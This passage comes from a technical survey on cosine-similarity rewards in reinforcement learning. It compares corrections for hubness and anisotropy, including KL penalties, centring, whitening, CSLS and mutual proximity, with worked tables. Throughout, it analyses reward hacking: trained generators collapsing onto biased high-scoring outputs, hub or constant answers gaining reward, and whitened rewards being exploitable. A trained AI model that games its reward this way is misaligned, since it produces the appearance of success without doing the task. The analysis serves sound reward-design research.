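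The researchers blame false positives, meaning rewards for behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction. To test the encoders, they took matching pairs of recordings and instructions and altered one side by negating the instruction, reversing the recording, swapping the order of two tasks or removing one of them. The altered pairs still received high scores, which is the same kind of error as the near-copies and negations described earlier. These scores aren't evidence of hubness, because each recording was still closely related to its instruction.

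Huang and colleagues also trained agents on simulated reward models, one that made false positives and one that missed successes, and found that the false positives lowered the final score more. Their theoretical argument is that a false positive makes the agent appear closer to the goal than it is, which removes a guarantee on how far its policy can fall short of the best one. The experiment is the stronger evidence, because losing this guarantee doesn't prove that performance will fall.

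### Has anyone changed only the geometry?

We found no run, including these, that compares two rewards differing only in the hubness or anisotropy of the embeddings. A clean test would train the same model twice with the same encoder and references, once with the original embeddings and once with corrected ones.

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment. It trained the image generator FLUX using HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP tuned on human preferences, as the reward. The reward is the cosine similarity between the image and prompt embeddings. HPS-v2.1 tends to overrate smooth, glossy images, and generators trained with it produce similar faces, styles and lighting whatever the prompt.

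The proposed correction adds a learned vector $b$ to the prompt's embedding $e$. With the generator frozen, Chen and colleagues choose $b$ to maximise the corrected reward of its images. They then train the generator using

$$\tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-),\qquad e_\pm=\frac{e\pm b}{\|e\pm b\|},$$

in place of $e$. The table compares the result with two versions of GRPO that use the uncorrected reward. GenEval tests whether an image shows the requested objects, and style coverage measures how much of the variety in real paintings the generated ones reproduce.

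| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval | Similarity between faces | Style coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.280 | 0.179 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.348 | 0.130 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.391 | 0.044 |
| Corrected reward | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.251 | 0.253 |

The two uncorrected runs had the highest rewards, but their images matched the prompts less well and were less varied. Growing candidate bias would produce this pattern, although the bias may come from the human preferences in the training data rather than the embedding geometry.

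The table doesn't isolate the effect of the correction, because the corrected run also used a different training method and updated the generator for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for each GRPO run. In a more informative test, Chen and colleagues put $b$ into DanceGRPO's reward and left the rest of the method unchanged. They report a better balance between quality and diversity there too.

Even this test doesn't show that the correction helps by removing a bias direction. When $b$ is short, $\tilde e$ is approximately $e+2b$, so the correction adds a direction to the prompt instead of removing one from the image. Since $b$ maximises similarity to images from the untrained generator, it probably points partly towards their mean. The corrected reward would then encourage the generator to stay close to its original average image, much as a penalty for drifting would.

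### Penalties for drifting from the starting model

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model $\pi$ moves away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

With a penalty weight of $1/\lambda$, the ideal solution, as Khalaf and colleagues set out, is

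$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}.$$

The penalty is very effective against strange texts. Suppose a meaningless hub text has 20 tokens, and the original model gives each one a probability of 1 in 1,000. The text then has a probability of $10^{-60}$. If it scores 0.5 more than ordinary answers and $\lambda=100$, the solution multiplies its odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$, which leaves it practically impossible.

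If the model already gives a generic answer with a probability of 1%, and that answer scores 0.1 more than the others, its probability can rise to 99.6% under the same penalty. A KL penalty should therefore protect well against the texts that Deguchi and colleagues found by search, but poorly against common phrases whose scores are modestly inflated.

The penalty also doesn't change the mix of match and bias. In the normal model used for best-of-100 selection, the ideal solution raises the expected match by $\lambda\sigma_M^2$ and the expected bias by $\lambda\sigma_B^2$. A stronger penalty reduces both increases in the same proportion. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize such penalties for limiting how far training goes without changing its direction, and note that developers have to find the right weight by trial and error.

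GRPO makes the penalty's weight harder to choose, because the penalty is set against advantages instead of raw rewards. When the standard deviation of a group's rewards falls from 0.072 to 0.013, as in the two groups from Krishnan and Evans, the same difference in reward counts over five times as much against a fixed penalty. The penalty is therefore relatively weaker when rewards are close together, which is also when differences between them are less informative.

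The choice of reference model also matters. Plashchinsky's penalty compares each version of the model only with the previous one. This limits each update, but the model could still move far from where it started over the 10,000 updates of the sentiment task. Liu and colleagues describe an alternative, DDRL, which penalises $D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\|\pi)$, the divergence from real data to the model. This divergence becomes large when the model stops producing some kinds of real example, so DDRL targets a loss of variety more directly than the usual penalty does.

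### Mixing rewards

A second reward helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two scorers measure the same match, but their candidate biases are independent, each with variance 1. Averaging the scores halves the variance of the bias. In best-of-100 selection, the expected match rises from 1.77 to 2.05, and the share of the score gain that comes from bias falls from a half to a third. If both scorers have the same bias, averaging does not reduce it.

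This fits the captioning results. CIDEr handles paraphrase poorly but gives little credit for repeated nouns, and L-CLIPScore has roughly the opposite weaknesses. Li, Peng and colleagues found that the exact proportions hardly mattered, with CIDEr staying between 115 and 117 whether L-CLIPScore had 30%, 50% or 70% of the weight. Adding human captions to L-CLIPScore without CIDEr recovered only about half of the loss, probably because the same encoder scored both comparisons.

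Combining related scorers helps less reliably. Chen and colleagues also trained generators on HPS-v2.1 combined with CLIP, the model it is derived from. For DanceGRPO, the similarity between faces fell from 0.348 to 0.252, but style coverage also fell, from 0.130 to 0.108.

Another approach is to reward the missing property directly. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* adds a grammar score from a small network trained to distinguish human captions from copies with repeated, missing or shuffled words. *Multimodal Knowledge Alignment with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines a CLIP reward with a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed GPT-2 and a reward for text that is likely under a language model. According to the paper, language models also give high probability to repetitive phrases, so a fluency reward alone might not prevent the repetition seen in captions.

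Adding a reward can also make things worse. When Zhang and colleagues added BLEU to their embedding reward and language check, the similarity of translations to the references fell from 0.72 to 0.62, though the comparison favours the simpler reward because it optimised similarity more directly. With the embedding reward and BLEU but no language check, similarity fell to 0.23, below its level before reinforcement learning, and the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. A score this low looks more like failed training than successful reward hacking, although they had expected mixed text to score high on similarity. They did not report a run with the embedding reward alone, which would show whether the encoder overrates mixed text.

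## Corrections that change the embeddings

A developer who cannot replace an encoder can still transform its embeddings before comparing them. Most of these transformations need only a mean and some variances, which the developer can estimate once from reference data.

### Subtracting the mean

Let $m$ be the mean embedding and $\hat m=m/\|m\|$ its direction. Ren and colleagues compare two ways of removing it:

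$$e'=\frac{e-m}{\|e-m\|}\ \text{ (subtraction)},\qquad e'=\frac{e-(e\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m}{\|e-(e\cdot\hat m)\,\hat m\|}\ \text{ (projection)}.$$

Subtraction takes the same vector from every embedding. Projection removes an embedding's whole component along the mean, however large it is.

The table again uses the three-dimensional bank with mean $(0.6,0,0)$ and the reference $(0.6,0,0.8)$. The last column is the dot product of the unchanged candidate with the centred reference, $e\cdot(r-m)$.

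| Candidate | Cosine before | After subtraction | After projection | Centring only the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly related: (0.6, 0.79, 0.125) | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated, leaning towards the mean: (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost along the mean: (0.995, 0, 0.1) | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Copy of the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The first two candidates swap places under every correction, as they should. The third is nearly the best constant answer, with a small component towards the reference. Projection removes everything except that component, and scaling to length one then enlarges it tenfold, so the candidate scores as high as a perfect copy. Ordinary texts are rarely so close to the mean direction, so a benchmark would not reveal the problem, but training could push outputs that close.

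Centring only the reference avoids this. It also removes the constant answer's advantage completely, because the vectors $r-m$ average to zero over the bank, so any fixed output has an average score of zero.

Subtracting the mean of general text leaves in place whatever the references share, such as a template, and a fixed output can still gain reward by matching it. Subtracting the bank's own mean removes what the references share, but also removes any reward for being on topic. It also distorts similarities when the bank is small. If the $N$ centred reference vectors have equal lengths, their average cosine with one another is $-1/(N-1)$, so when $N = 2$ the two references become exact opposites even if they have nearly the same meaning.

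Centring does not change Euclidean distances, since it moves all points by the same amount. The robot reward that Schaffer and colleagues propose would therefore also need its embeddings scaled to length one, after centring. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, Nielsen and Hansen (2023) confirm that scaling removes the hubs from Gaussian points only if their mean is zero.

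The gains are small on current encoders. Ren and colleagues applied projection to 38 encoders and tested them on more than 600 tasks. Classification clearly improved for 29 encoders and clearly worsened for none, and the improvement was more consistent for encoders with a longer mean vector (a correlation of 0.72). Retrieval improved for 22 encoders and worsened for four, but five models from the Snowflake family accounted for about four fifths of the total retrieval effect.

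Projection did better than subtraction on retrieval for 35 of the 38. Ren and colleagues attribute this to projection using only the direction of the mean, so that an error in the mean's estimated length has no effect. That probably explains little of the difference. They estimated the mean from 100,000 sentences, which leaves very little error, and only a small part of that error would normally be in the mean's length.

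### Removing strong directions and rescaling coordinates

Mu and Viswanath (2018) proposed subtracting the mean and then also removing the $D$ principal directions $p_1,\dots,p_D$ with the greatest variance:

$$e'=(e-m)-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(p_i\cdot(e-m)\big)\,p_i.$$

This correction deals with a few dominant directions and leaves the variances in the other directions as unequal as before. Ren and colleagues compared it with other corrections on five encoders. The table shows the change in average benchmark score in percentage points. Whitening, in the last column, equalises the variance in all directions.

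| Encoder | Length of mean | Subtraction | Projection | Mean and top direction | Mean and top three | Whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | +0.59 | +0.62 | +0.56 | +0.58 | −5.18 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | +0.40 | +0.69 | +0.87 | +0.78 | −0.64 |
| BGE-base v1.5 | 0.59 | +0.22 | +0.23 | +0.26 | +0.14 | −1.79 |
| nomic v1 | 0.59 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.07 | −0.04 | −0.70 |
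| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | +0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Ren and colleagues find it puzzling that projection and removal of the top direction give such similar results, since the mean and the top direction are often nearly perpendicular. A simple explanation is that the method that removes the top direction also subtracts the mean. Compared with subtraction alone, removing the top direction changed the score by at most 0.05 points for four of the encoders. The change was larger for Snowflake-m, whose top direction was closest to the mean (a cosine of 0.51).

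Removing directions helps raw language models more. In Parupudi's test, described earlier, removing only the top direction gave over 40% of the gain from removing ten. On the ten well-spread encoders, removing ten directions lowered the average rank correlation with correct labels by 0.014, so their leading directions carry useful information.

Standardisation, which Timkey and van Schijndel used against dominant dimensions, rescales every coordinate by its own standard deviation:

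$$e'_i=\frac{e_i-m_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Standardisation fixed the earlier example in which a full stop outweighed the content, but it works only when the dominant direction lines up with a coordinate. Suppose two coordinates are $a+b$ and $a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent with variances 16 and 1. Both coordinates then have variance 17, so standardisation divides them by the same number and $a$ dominates as much as before.

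### Whitening

Whitening corrects that case by rotating the embeddings to their principal directions before rescaling. With $N$ embeddings, it uses the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}(e_j-m)(e_j-m)^{\top}=U\Lambda U^{\top},\qquad e'=\Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^{\top}(e-m).$$

The columns of $U$ are the principal directions, and the diagonal of $\Lambda$ holds their variances. After the transformation, the mean is zero, the coordinates are uncorrelated and every direction has variance 1. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a version that also reduces the number of dimensions, which a developer can do by keeping only the directions with the greatest variance.

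Whitening made all five encoders in the table worse, even though it removes both forms of anisotropy. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested it on eight other models in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*. Average classification accuracy fell for all eight, from a drop of 2.5 points for a BERT model tuned for similarity to 15 points for LLaMA. On sentence similarity, whitening helped the untuned BERT and LLaMA but not SimCSE, and it hurt OpenAI's encoder. Forooghi and colleagues suspect that whitening helps only models that haven't been fine-tuned.

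Too little data may account for part of the damage. LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, but one of the datasets has only 3,777 texts. If the researchers fitted the whitening to that dataset, at least 320 directions had no variance. Accuracy on that dataset fell from 90% to 61%. But Ren and colleagues fitted their whitening to 100,000 sentences and still saw losses, so some of the unequal variance in a tuned encoder must be useful.

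### Hubs in Sentence-BERT embeddings

Nielsen and Hansen tested a correction aimed at hubs. They trained 540 Sentence-BERT models, which are language models tuned so that distances between sentence embeddings reflect meaning. They varied the base model, distance measure, normalisation and random seed, and added four public models trained on much more data. They then classified each text by the labels of its nearest neighbours in Euclidean distance.

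Their correction, f-norm, sorts the values of each coordinate and replaces them with the same number of sorted draws from a standard normal distribution. It then scales each embedding to length one. The correction keeps the order of the texts along each coordinate but removes the differences in mean and variance. They also tried mutual proximity, which adjusts distances according to neighbours, both alone and combined with f-norm. The table gives the error rate and the skewness of 10-occurrences for the public models on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of forum posts.

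| Encoder | Uncorrected | f-norm | Mutual proximity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 32.4%, 11.45 | 32.4%, 2.22 | 30.2%, 16.24 | 30.0%, 1.88 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 29.5%, 11.53 | 29.3%, 2.32 | 27.2%, 15.80 | 27.2%, 1.98 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 32.2%, 6.61 | 31.5%, 2.53 | 29.1%, 11.20 | 29.6%, 2.05 |
| multi-qa-distilbert-cos-v1 | 31.8%, 7.58 | 31.6%, 2.15 | 29.2%, 13.06 | 28.9%, 1.89 |

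Combining f-norm with mutual proximity cut skewness by 69% to 83% and the number of errors by 7% to 9%. F-norm alone removed most of the skewness but hardly any errors, while mutual proximity alone removed nearly all of the errors that the combination did but raised the skewness.

The likely reason is a set of 268 blank posts. Before correction, ten of them had k-occurrences above 100 and 252 had zero. Blank posts presumably have identical embeddings, so the ten nearest neighbours of each are other blanks, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order would pick the same ten every time. Ten points with counts of about 268 among 18,846 posts would raise a skewness of 2 to roughly 8 if the other counts have a standard deviation of 9. F-norm separates the blanks because it gives tied values different replacements, which mutual proximity can't do. Much of the fall in skewness would then come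 from breaking ties rather than from reducing hubs among meaningful texts. The Robin Hood index, which a few extreme points barely affect, followed the errors better. It fell from 0.35–0.39 to 0.28–0.30 under mutual proximity and only to 0.33–0.35 under f-norm.

On AG News and Yahoo Answers, where skewness was less extreme, the public models started at a skewness of about 2, and the combination changed their error rates by at most 0.3 points. Among the models that Nielsen and Hansen trained themselves, the combination reduced errors whenever skewness exceeded 3. For one mid-sized model trained with cosine similarity, errors fell by 7% to 13% across the three collections. Nielsen and Hansen caution that f-norm also removes dominant dimensions, so less hubness may not be the only reason for the gains.

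### Training for an even spread

Contrastive training is the most common way to get an encoder with well-spread embeddings, but it can leave a long mean vector, as in Multilingual E5-large, or a dominant coordinate, as in E5-Mistral. It is also not always necessary, since the embeddings of Multilingual BERT, an ordinary language model in Parupudi's sample, were well spread without it.

A developer can also add a penalty for uneven variance to the training loss. If $V$ lists the variances along the $d$ principal directions, one measure of unevenness, which IsoScore uses, is

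$$\left\|\frac{\sqrt d}{\|V\|}\,V-\mathbf 1\right\|,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. It is zero when all variances are equal. Experience with such penalties is mixed. Mickus and Attieh (2024), in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, cite studies in which a more even spread helped retrieval and matching across languages, one in which it hurt an encoder already undergoing fine-tuning for sentence similarity, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, which they credit with finding that anisotropy helped fine-tuning on many tasks.

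### Does anisotropy do harm?

These results are part of a wider dispute over whether embeddings should be spread evenly. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) found that strongly anisotropic embeddings gave high-quality clusters, and that a more even spread does not necessarily improve clustering. Mickus and Attieh go further and argue that an even spread is incompatible with well-defined clusters, because good clusters require small distances between members of a group, while an even spread requires large distances between all points. Linear classifiers also benefit from tight clusters, since they do best when all the examples of a class collapse to one point.

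To test this, they adjusted embeddings directly to help a linear classifier on four tasks, two of which used sentence embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. During training, the clusters became tighter and the variance became less even. The correlations between the two measures ranged from −0.81 to −0.98.

The general claim is too strong, because tight clusters placed at equal distances in both directions along every axis are perfectly separated and together have the same variance in every direction. The conflict does arise when there are fewer clusters than dimensions, since $K$ clusters that have each shrunk to a point vary along at most $K-1$ directions. Two sentiment classes in 384 dimensions are an extreme case.

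Some of the unevenness that looks like a defect in embeddings can be information about groups. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the sentence embeddings of invoices were uneven overall but almost perfectly even within each cluster once the researchers subtracted that cluster's mean. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) reports a similar result for BERT and RoBERTa, though GPT-2 stayed uneven. Centring each cluster separately would be risky in a reward because it removes the differences between clusters. If the clusters correspond to kinds of outcome, an output of the wrong kind could match a reference perfectly.

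Most similarity rewards have to rank outputs by degree, which makes them more like sentence similarity and retrieval than classification or clustering. They also use the cosine directly, whereas a classifier learns its own weights and can ignore a dominant direction or a constant offset. Mickus and Attieh accept that clusters generally hurt tasks that rank by degree, because similarity changes abruptly at cluster borders. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* similarly places similarity and retrieval among the tasks that favour an even spread. A reward that only has to separate success from failure is closer to classification and benefits from tight clusters.

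The opposing case is a good argument against whitening by default, but a weak one against subtracting the mean, which leaves the distances between clusters unchanged. None of these benchmarks contains outputs that a policy has optimised against the score, so a correction that doesn't improve results on ordinary text may still be worthwhile if it stops a constant answer from earning a reward.

### Centring images and captions separately

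For CLIP, a single mean isn't enough, because images and captions form separate cones. Kim, Kwon and Uh (2024), in *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models*, subtract the mean image embedding $C_I$ from each image and the mean text embedding $C_T$ from each description before taking the cosine:

$$\text{HCS}(x,a)=100\cdot\cos\big(E_I(x)-C_I,\;E_T(a)-C_T\big).$$

They used this score to detect attributes such as glasses or a beard in celebrity photos. Accuracy rose from 79.8% with the plain cosine to 81.7%, and the F1 score, which balances missed attributes against false alarms, rose from 0.575 to 0.616.

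Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues (2026), in *RA-ClipScore*, object that the score for one attribute depends on which others are on the list. With two attributes, $C_T$ is the midpoint between them, so their centred embeddings are exact opposites and

$$\text{HCS}(x,a_1)=-\text{HCS}(x,a_2),$$

even if the two are synonyms. This is the small-bank problem described above. In an example with six attributes, deleting "long hair" from the list reduced the score for "short hair" almost to zero, and deleting "elder" nearly doubled the score for "young". When Lu and colleagues added 12 attributes that had nothing to do with faces, the centred score fell slightly below the plain cosine (79.3% against 79.4% accuracy, and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.421 against 0.440).

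They were promoting a rival metric, but the algebra is correct. The objection applies to estimating the text mean from a short or unsuitable list, which a developer can avoid by using thousands of varied captions. They also argue that the method is reliable only if the generated images resemble those used to compute the image mean, and this condition is harder for a reward to meet.

### Projecting onto the line from baseline to goal

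Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, developed a correction for robot rewards that needs no reference data. The basic reward is the CLIP cosine between the current camera image and a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The correction adds a baseline description, "a humanoid robot". Let $s$, $g$ and $b$ be the embeddings of the image, the goal and the baseline, all of length one, and let $p$ be the point nearest to $s$ on the straight line through $b$ and $g$. The reward is

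$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha p+(1-\alpha)s-g\big\|^2 .$$

Since $s-p$ is perpendicular to the line, this is the same as

$$R(s)=1-\tfrac12\|p-g\|^2-\tfrac12(1-\alpha)^2\|s-p\|^2 .$$

With $\alpha=0$ the reward is the plain cosine. A larger $\alpha$ gives less weight to the image's distance from the line, and with $\alpha=1$ only the position along the line affects the reward. That position depends on the image only through $s\cdot g-s\cdot b$, which measures how much closer the image is to the goal than to the baseline. An image therefore gains nothing from being close to all captions alike. Full projection removes the candidate bias that goal and baseline share, but it also discards any relevant feature on which the two descriptions do not differ.

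The researchers compared values of $\alpha$ on two simple control tasks. Agents learned to balance a pole with or without the correction. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the plain CLIP reward tracked the car's progress poorly and training failed. After the researchers gave the scene realistic textures and applied the correction, the reward rose smoothly towards the summit, and agents succeeded every time for most values of $\alpha$. For the kneeling humanoid, they measured how well the reward agreed with human labels of individual images. Values of $\alpha$ above zero improved the agreement, most for small CLIP models, and intermediate values were usually better than 0 or 1.

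The paper's best-known results don't use the correction. With $\alpha=0$ and the largest public CLIP model, the humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and the splits, with a success rate of 100%. For each pose, Rocamonde and colleagues evaluated the version of the policy with the highest CLIP reward, so high reward coincided with success in those five cases. For crossed arms and standing on one leg, the version with the highest reward never succeeded. With three smaller CLIP models, the humanoid failed to learn kneeling. The researchers did not train the humanoid with the correction, so we can't tell whether it would have made the failed runs succeed, and they left robustness to stronger optimisation for future work.

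### When the policy leaves the reference data

A correction estimated from reference data may not suit what the policy produces later, and this matters more if the correction rescales the candidate. The formula $e\cdot(r-m)$ does not rescale it, and a habit that shifts all output embeddings by the same vector still gains nothing on average across the bank. Standardisation and whitening do rescale it, because they divide the candidate's coordinates by the references' standard deviations. If no reference contains an emoji, the direction that encodes emojis may have almost no variance in the bank, and one emoji in an output can produce a very large coordinate.

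Estimating the statistics from the policy's own outputs would make the reward change during training. Once the outputs became alike, subtracting their mean would leave mostly noise, which scaling to length one would enlarge. Nielsen and Hansen applied their f-norm to training and test texts together. Used the same way in a reward, it would make an output's score depend on the other outputs in the batch.

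Whitening gives an optimiser the most to exploit. In a two-dimensional example, the directions are independent and their coordinates average zero in the reference data. One direction encodes content and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The other encodes a trivial detail, such as the background colour in a robot's camera image, and has a standard deviation of 0.001. The goal has coordinates $(0.1, 0.001)$.

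| Candidate | Cosine before whitening | Cosine after whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Right content, ordinary background: (0.1, −0.001) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Wrong content, exaggerated background: (−0.1, 0.01) | −0.99 | 0.63 |

A change of 0.01 in the second direction is tiny in the encoder's output but equals ten standard deviations, enough to reverse the ranking. With hundreds of directions, each would matter less, but more of them could be exploited in the same way. This exploit works best when the goal is fixed, as in a robot task, or when the reward picks the nearest reference from a bank. If every prompt has its own reference, the same exaggeration helps with some prompts and hurts with others. These are inferences from the formula, since none of these studies trained a policy on whitened embeddings.

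*Zipfian Whitening* (2024) acknowledges that dividing by very small values is numerically unstable. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to each variance before dividing, but the constant has to be large enough to limit the magnification. Ren and colleagues used $10^{-6}$. For E5-large-instruct, whose average variance per direction is about 0.00027, that constant would still magnify a direction with no variance about 16 times as much as an average one. Dropping the low-variance directions is safer, and with a small bank it is unavoidable, because 245 reference images vary along at most 244 directions. However, the reward can no longer detect errors along the dropped directions.

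## Corrections that change the score

A developer can also leave the embeddings alone and correct the similarity score. Many such corrections start from the raw score $s(x,y)$ of a candidate $y$ against a reference $x$ and subtract up to three terms:

$$s'(x,y)=s(x,y)-c-a(x)-b(y).$$

The first is a constant, the second depends only on the reference, and the third depends only on the candidate. When the reference is fixed, only $b(y)$ can change the ranking and remove a hub candidate's lead.

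### Rescaling every score in the same way

Raw BERTScore values bunch together near the top of the scale. To make them easier to read, Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the metric, averaged the scores of one million random pairs of sentences from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. With this average as the baseline $b$, the rescaled score is

$$\hat s=\frac{s-b}{1-b}.$$

After the correction, a random pair scores about 0 and a perfect match still scores 1. By design, the order of the candidates stays the same.

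*RECOM* (2026), which tests automatic metrics on answers to open-ended Reddit questions, shows how misleading raw BERTScores are. Different language models' answers averaged 85.3% to 86.6%, but answers paired with replies to other questions still scored 84.2%. Rescaling, with a baseline that the figures imply is about 81.7%, lowered the models' scores to between 19.8% and 26.6% and the mismatched pairs' score to 13.8%. The mismatched pairs stay above zero because the baseline comes from general web text, and Reddit replies resemble one another more than random web sentences do. *RECOM* therefore recommends reporting a random baseline from the same data alongside the rescaled scores.

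This rescaling affects a reward only by changing the score's weight. A baseline of 0.817 makes differences between candidates about 5.5 times as large, which increases their influence when a developer adds the score to other rewards. Wang and colleagues, who reward role-playing dialogue with BERTScore, switch the rescaling off. They normalise each reward within its group before adding the rewards, so rescaling would have made almost no difference. It could even have removed information, because they clip scores at zero and rescaling can push the scores of weak answers below zero.

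For Tibetan, Zhang and colleagues use a similar rescaling with a cut-off. Candidates above the cut-off stay in the same order, so a hub among them keeps its lead.

### Four corrections for candidates that are close to everything

Retrieval researchers have developed several corrections that include a term that depends on the candidate. To use one in a reward, a developer can measure how close each candidate is to a fixed set of other references, such as those for other prompts.

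Cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), which Lample and colleagues proposed in 2018 for translating words, subtracts a term for each side:

$$\mathrm{CSLS}(x,y)=2\cos(x,y)-\rho(x)-\rho(y).$$

Here $\rho(y)$ is the candidate's average cosine with its $k$ nearest references, and $\rho(x)$ is the reference's average cosine with its $k$ nearest candidates.

Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval*, correct only the candidate's side:

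$$s'(x,y)=\cos(x,y)-\alpha\,\rho(y).$$

The weight $\alpha$ and the number of neighbours $k$ are tuned on held-out data. With one fixed reference, CSLS ranks candidates exactly as this formula does with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, because $\rho(x)$ is constant and halving the CSLS expression doesn't change the order. CSLS therefore subtracts only half of the candidate's average closeness to its neighbours.

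The non-iterative contextual dissimilarity measure (NICDM) works with distances. Salvy and colleagues give it as

$$d'(x,y)=d(x,y)\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_x\,\mu_y}},$$

where $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the average distances from each point to its $K$ nearest neighbours and $\bar\mu$ is the average over all points. A hub has a small $\mu$, so its distances grow. With one reference, $\bar\mu$ and $\mu_x$ multiply every candidate's distance by the same number and leave the order unchanged.

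Mutual proximity, from the work of Schnitzer and colleagues on reducing hubs, turns a distance into a probability. It is the share of other points $z$ that are further away from both $x$ and $y$ than these two are from each other:

$$\mathrm{MP}(x,y)=P_z\big(d(x,z)>d(x,y)\ \text{and}\ d(y,z)>d(x,y)\big).$$

A faster version assumes that the distances from each point follow a normal distribution and multiplies the two probabilities. Feldbauer and colleagues' software includes exact and approximate versions. Running time grows with the square of the number of points for the exact versions and linearly for the approximate ones.

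### A hub candidate loses its lead

For a worked example, take a bank of 100 references. Each has length one, with a component of 0.6 along a direction that all of them share and 0.8 along a direction of its own. Any two references have a cosine of 0.36. Four candidates compete for one of these references:

- The hub points exactly along the shared direction.
- The fair attempt has 0.6 along the shared direction and 0.25 along the reference's own direction. The rest of it lies along a direction that no reference uses.
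- The unrelated answer has 0.6 along the shared direction and nothing else in common with any reference.
- The copy is identical to the reference.

In the table, $k=3$, $\rho(x)$ is assumed to be 0.5, and the neighbour averages exclude the target reference. The NICDM column omits factors that are the same for all four candidates, and lower NICDM values are better.

| Candidate | Cosine | Average cosine with 3 nearest other references | CSLS | Nearest neighbour normalisation, α = 1 | NICDM distance | Mutual proximity |
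|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Fair attempt | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Unrelated answer | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.14 | 0 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Copy | 1.00 | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |

The hub scores higher than the fair attempt on plain cosine but lower under all four corrections. CSLS and NICDM remove only part of the hub's advantage, so it still scores higher than the unrelated answer. Nearest neighbour normalisation with $\alpha=1$ and mutual proximity both remove all of it. But because mutual proximity only counts how many points are further away, it gives the fair attempt and the copy the same score, so it can't reward a policy for turning a fair attempt into an excellent one. Its normal approximation would give the two different scores, though perhaps only slightly.

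If $k$ covers the whole bank and $\alpha=1$, nearest neighbour normalisation becomes $e_y\cdot(e_x-m)$, which is the same as centring only the reference. A smaller $k$ also penalises a candidate that is a hub within one cluster of references but not across the whole bank. But it penalises correct answers that many prompts share, too. If the answer to 50 customer questions is roughly "no, the warranty doesn't cover this", a perfect copy of one reference has a cosine of perhaps 0.98 with its neighbours, so it scores only 0.02. Group normalisation would then enlarge the small differences that remain, including noise. Removing near-duplicates of the target reference from the bank should prevent this.

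The reference term becomes useful when a reward uses the nearest references in a bank, as the proposed robot reward does. It lowers the similarity scores of hub references, so they stop being the nearest match for unrelated outputs. It does not correct for hub candidates, so a bank reward may need both terms.

### Gains in search

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on searches for the photograph that matches a caption. They estimated each photograph's bias from training captions, because the photographs are the candidates here. The table gives recall at 1.

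| Model and benchmark | Uncorrected | Bias from the same benchmark's captions | Bias from the other benchmark's captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 58.8% | 64.6% | 63.7% |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 30.4% | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| SigLIP, Flickr30k | 74.6% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| SigLIP, MS-COCO | 47.2% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| BEiT-3 Large trained on Flickr30k, Flickr30k | 88.0% | 87.8% | 87.7% |

CLIP's most popular MS-COCO photograph ranked first for 162 captions before the correction and 48 after it. The correction helped released models most and did little for models already trained on the benchmark. When the bank of captions used for the correction came from the other benchmark, most of the gain remained on Flickr30k, but less than half remained for CLIP on MS-COCO. A reward's bank should therefore resemble the outputs the reward will score.

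Candidate bias can also involve social bias. For captions that named an occupation but no gender, CLIP's top six results leaned towards men by 0.348 (the number of men minus the number of women, divided by six). The correction reduced this to 0.072, and the share of captions whose top result showed the right occupation rose from 56.5% to 69.6%.

Salvy and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which distance-based scaling methods consistently made nearest-neighbour classification more accurate. Mutual proximity also reduced errors on forum posts in the Sentence-BERT experiments described earlier. Both gains were measured on fixed collections, where nothing adapts to the correction.

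### GICDM and the risk of correcting too much

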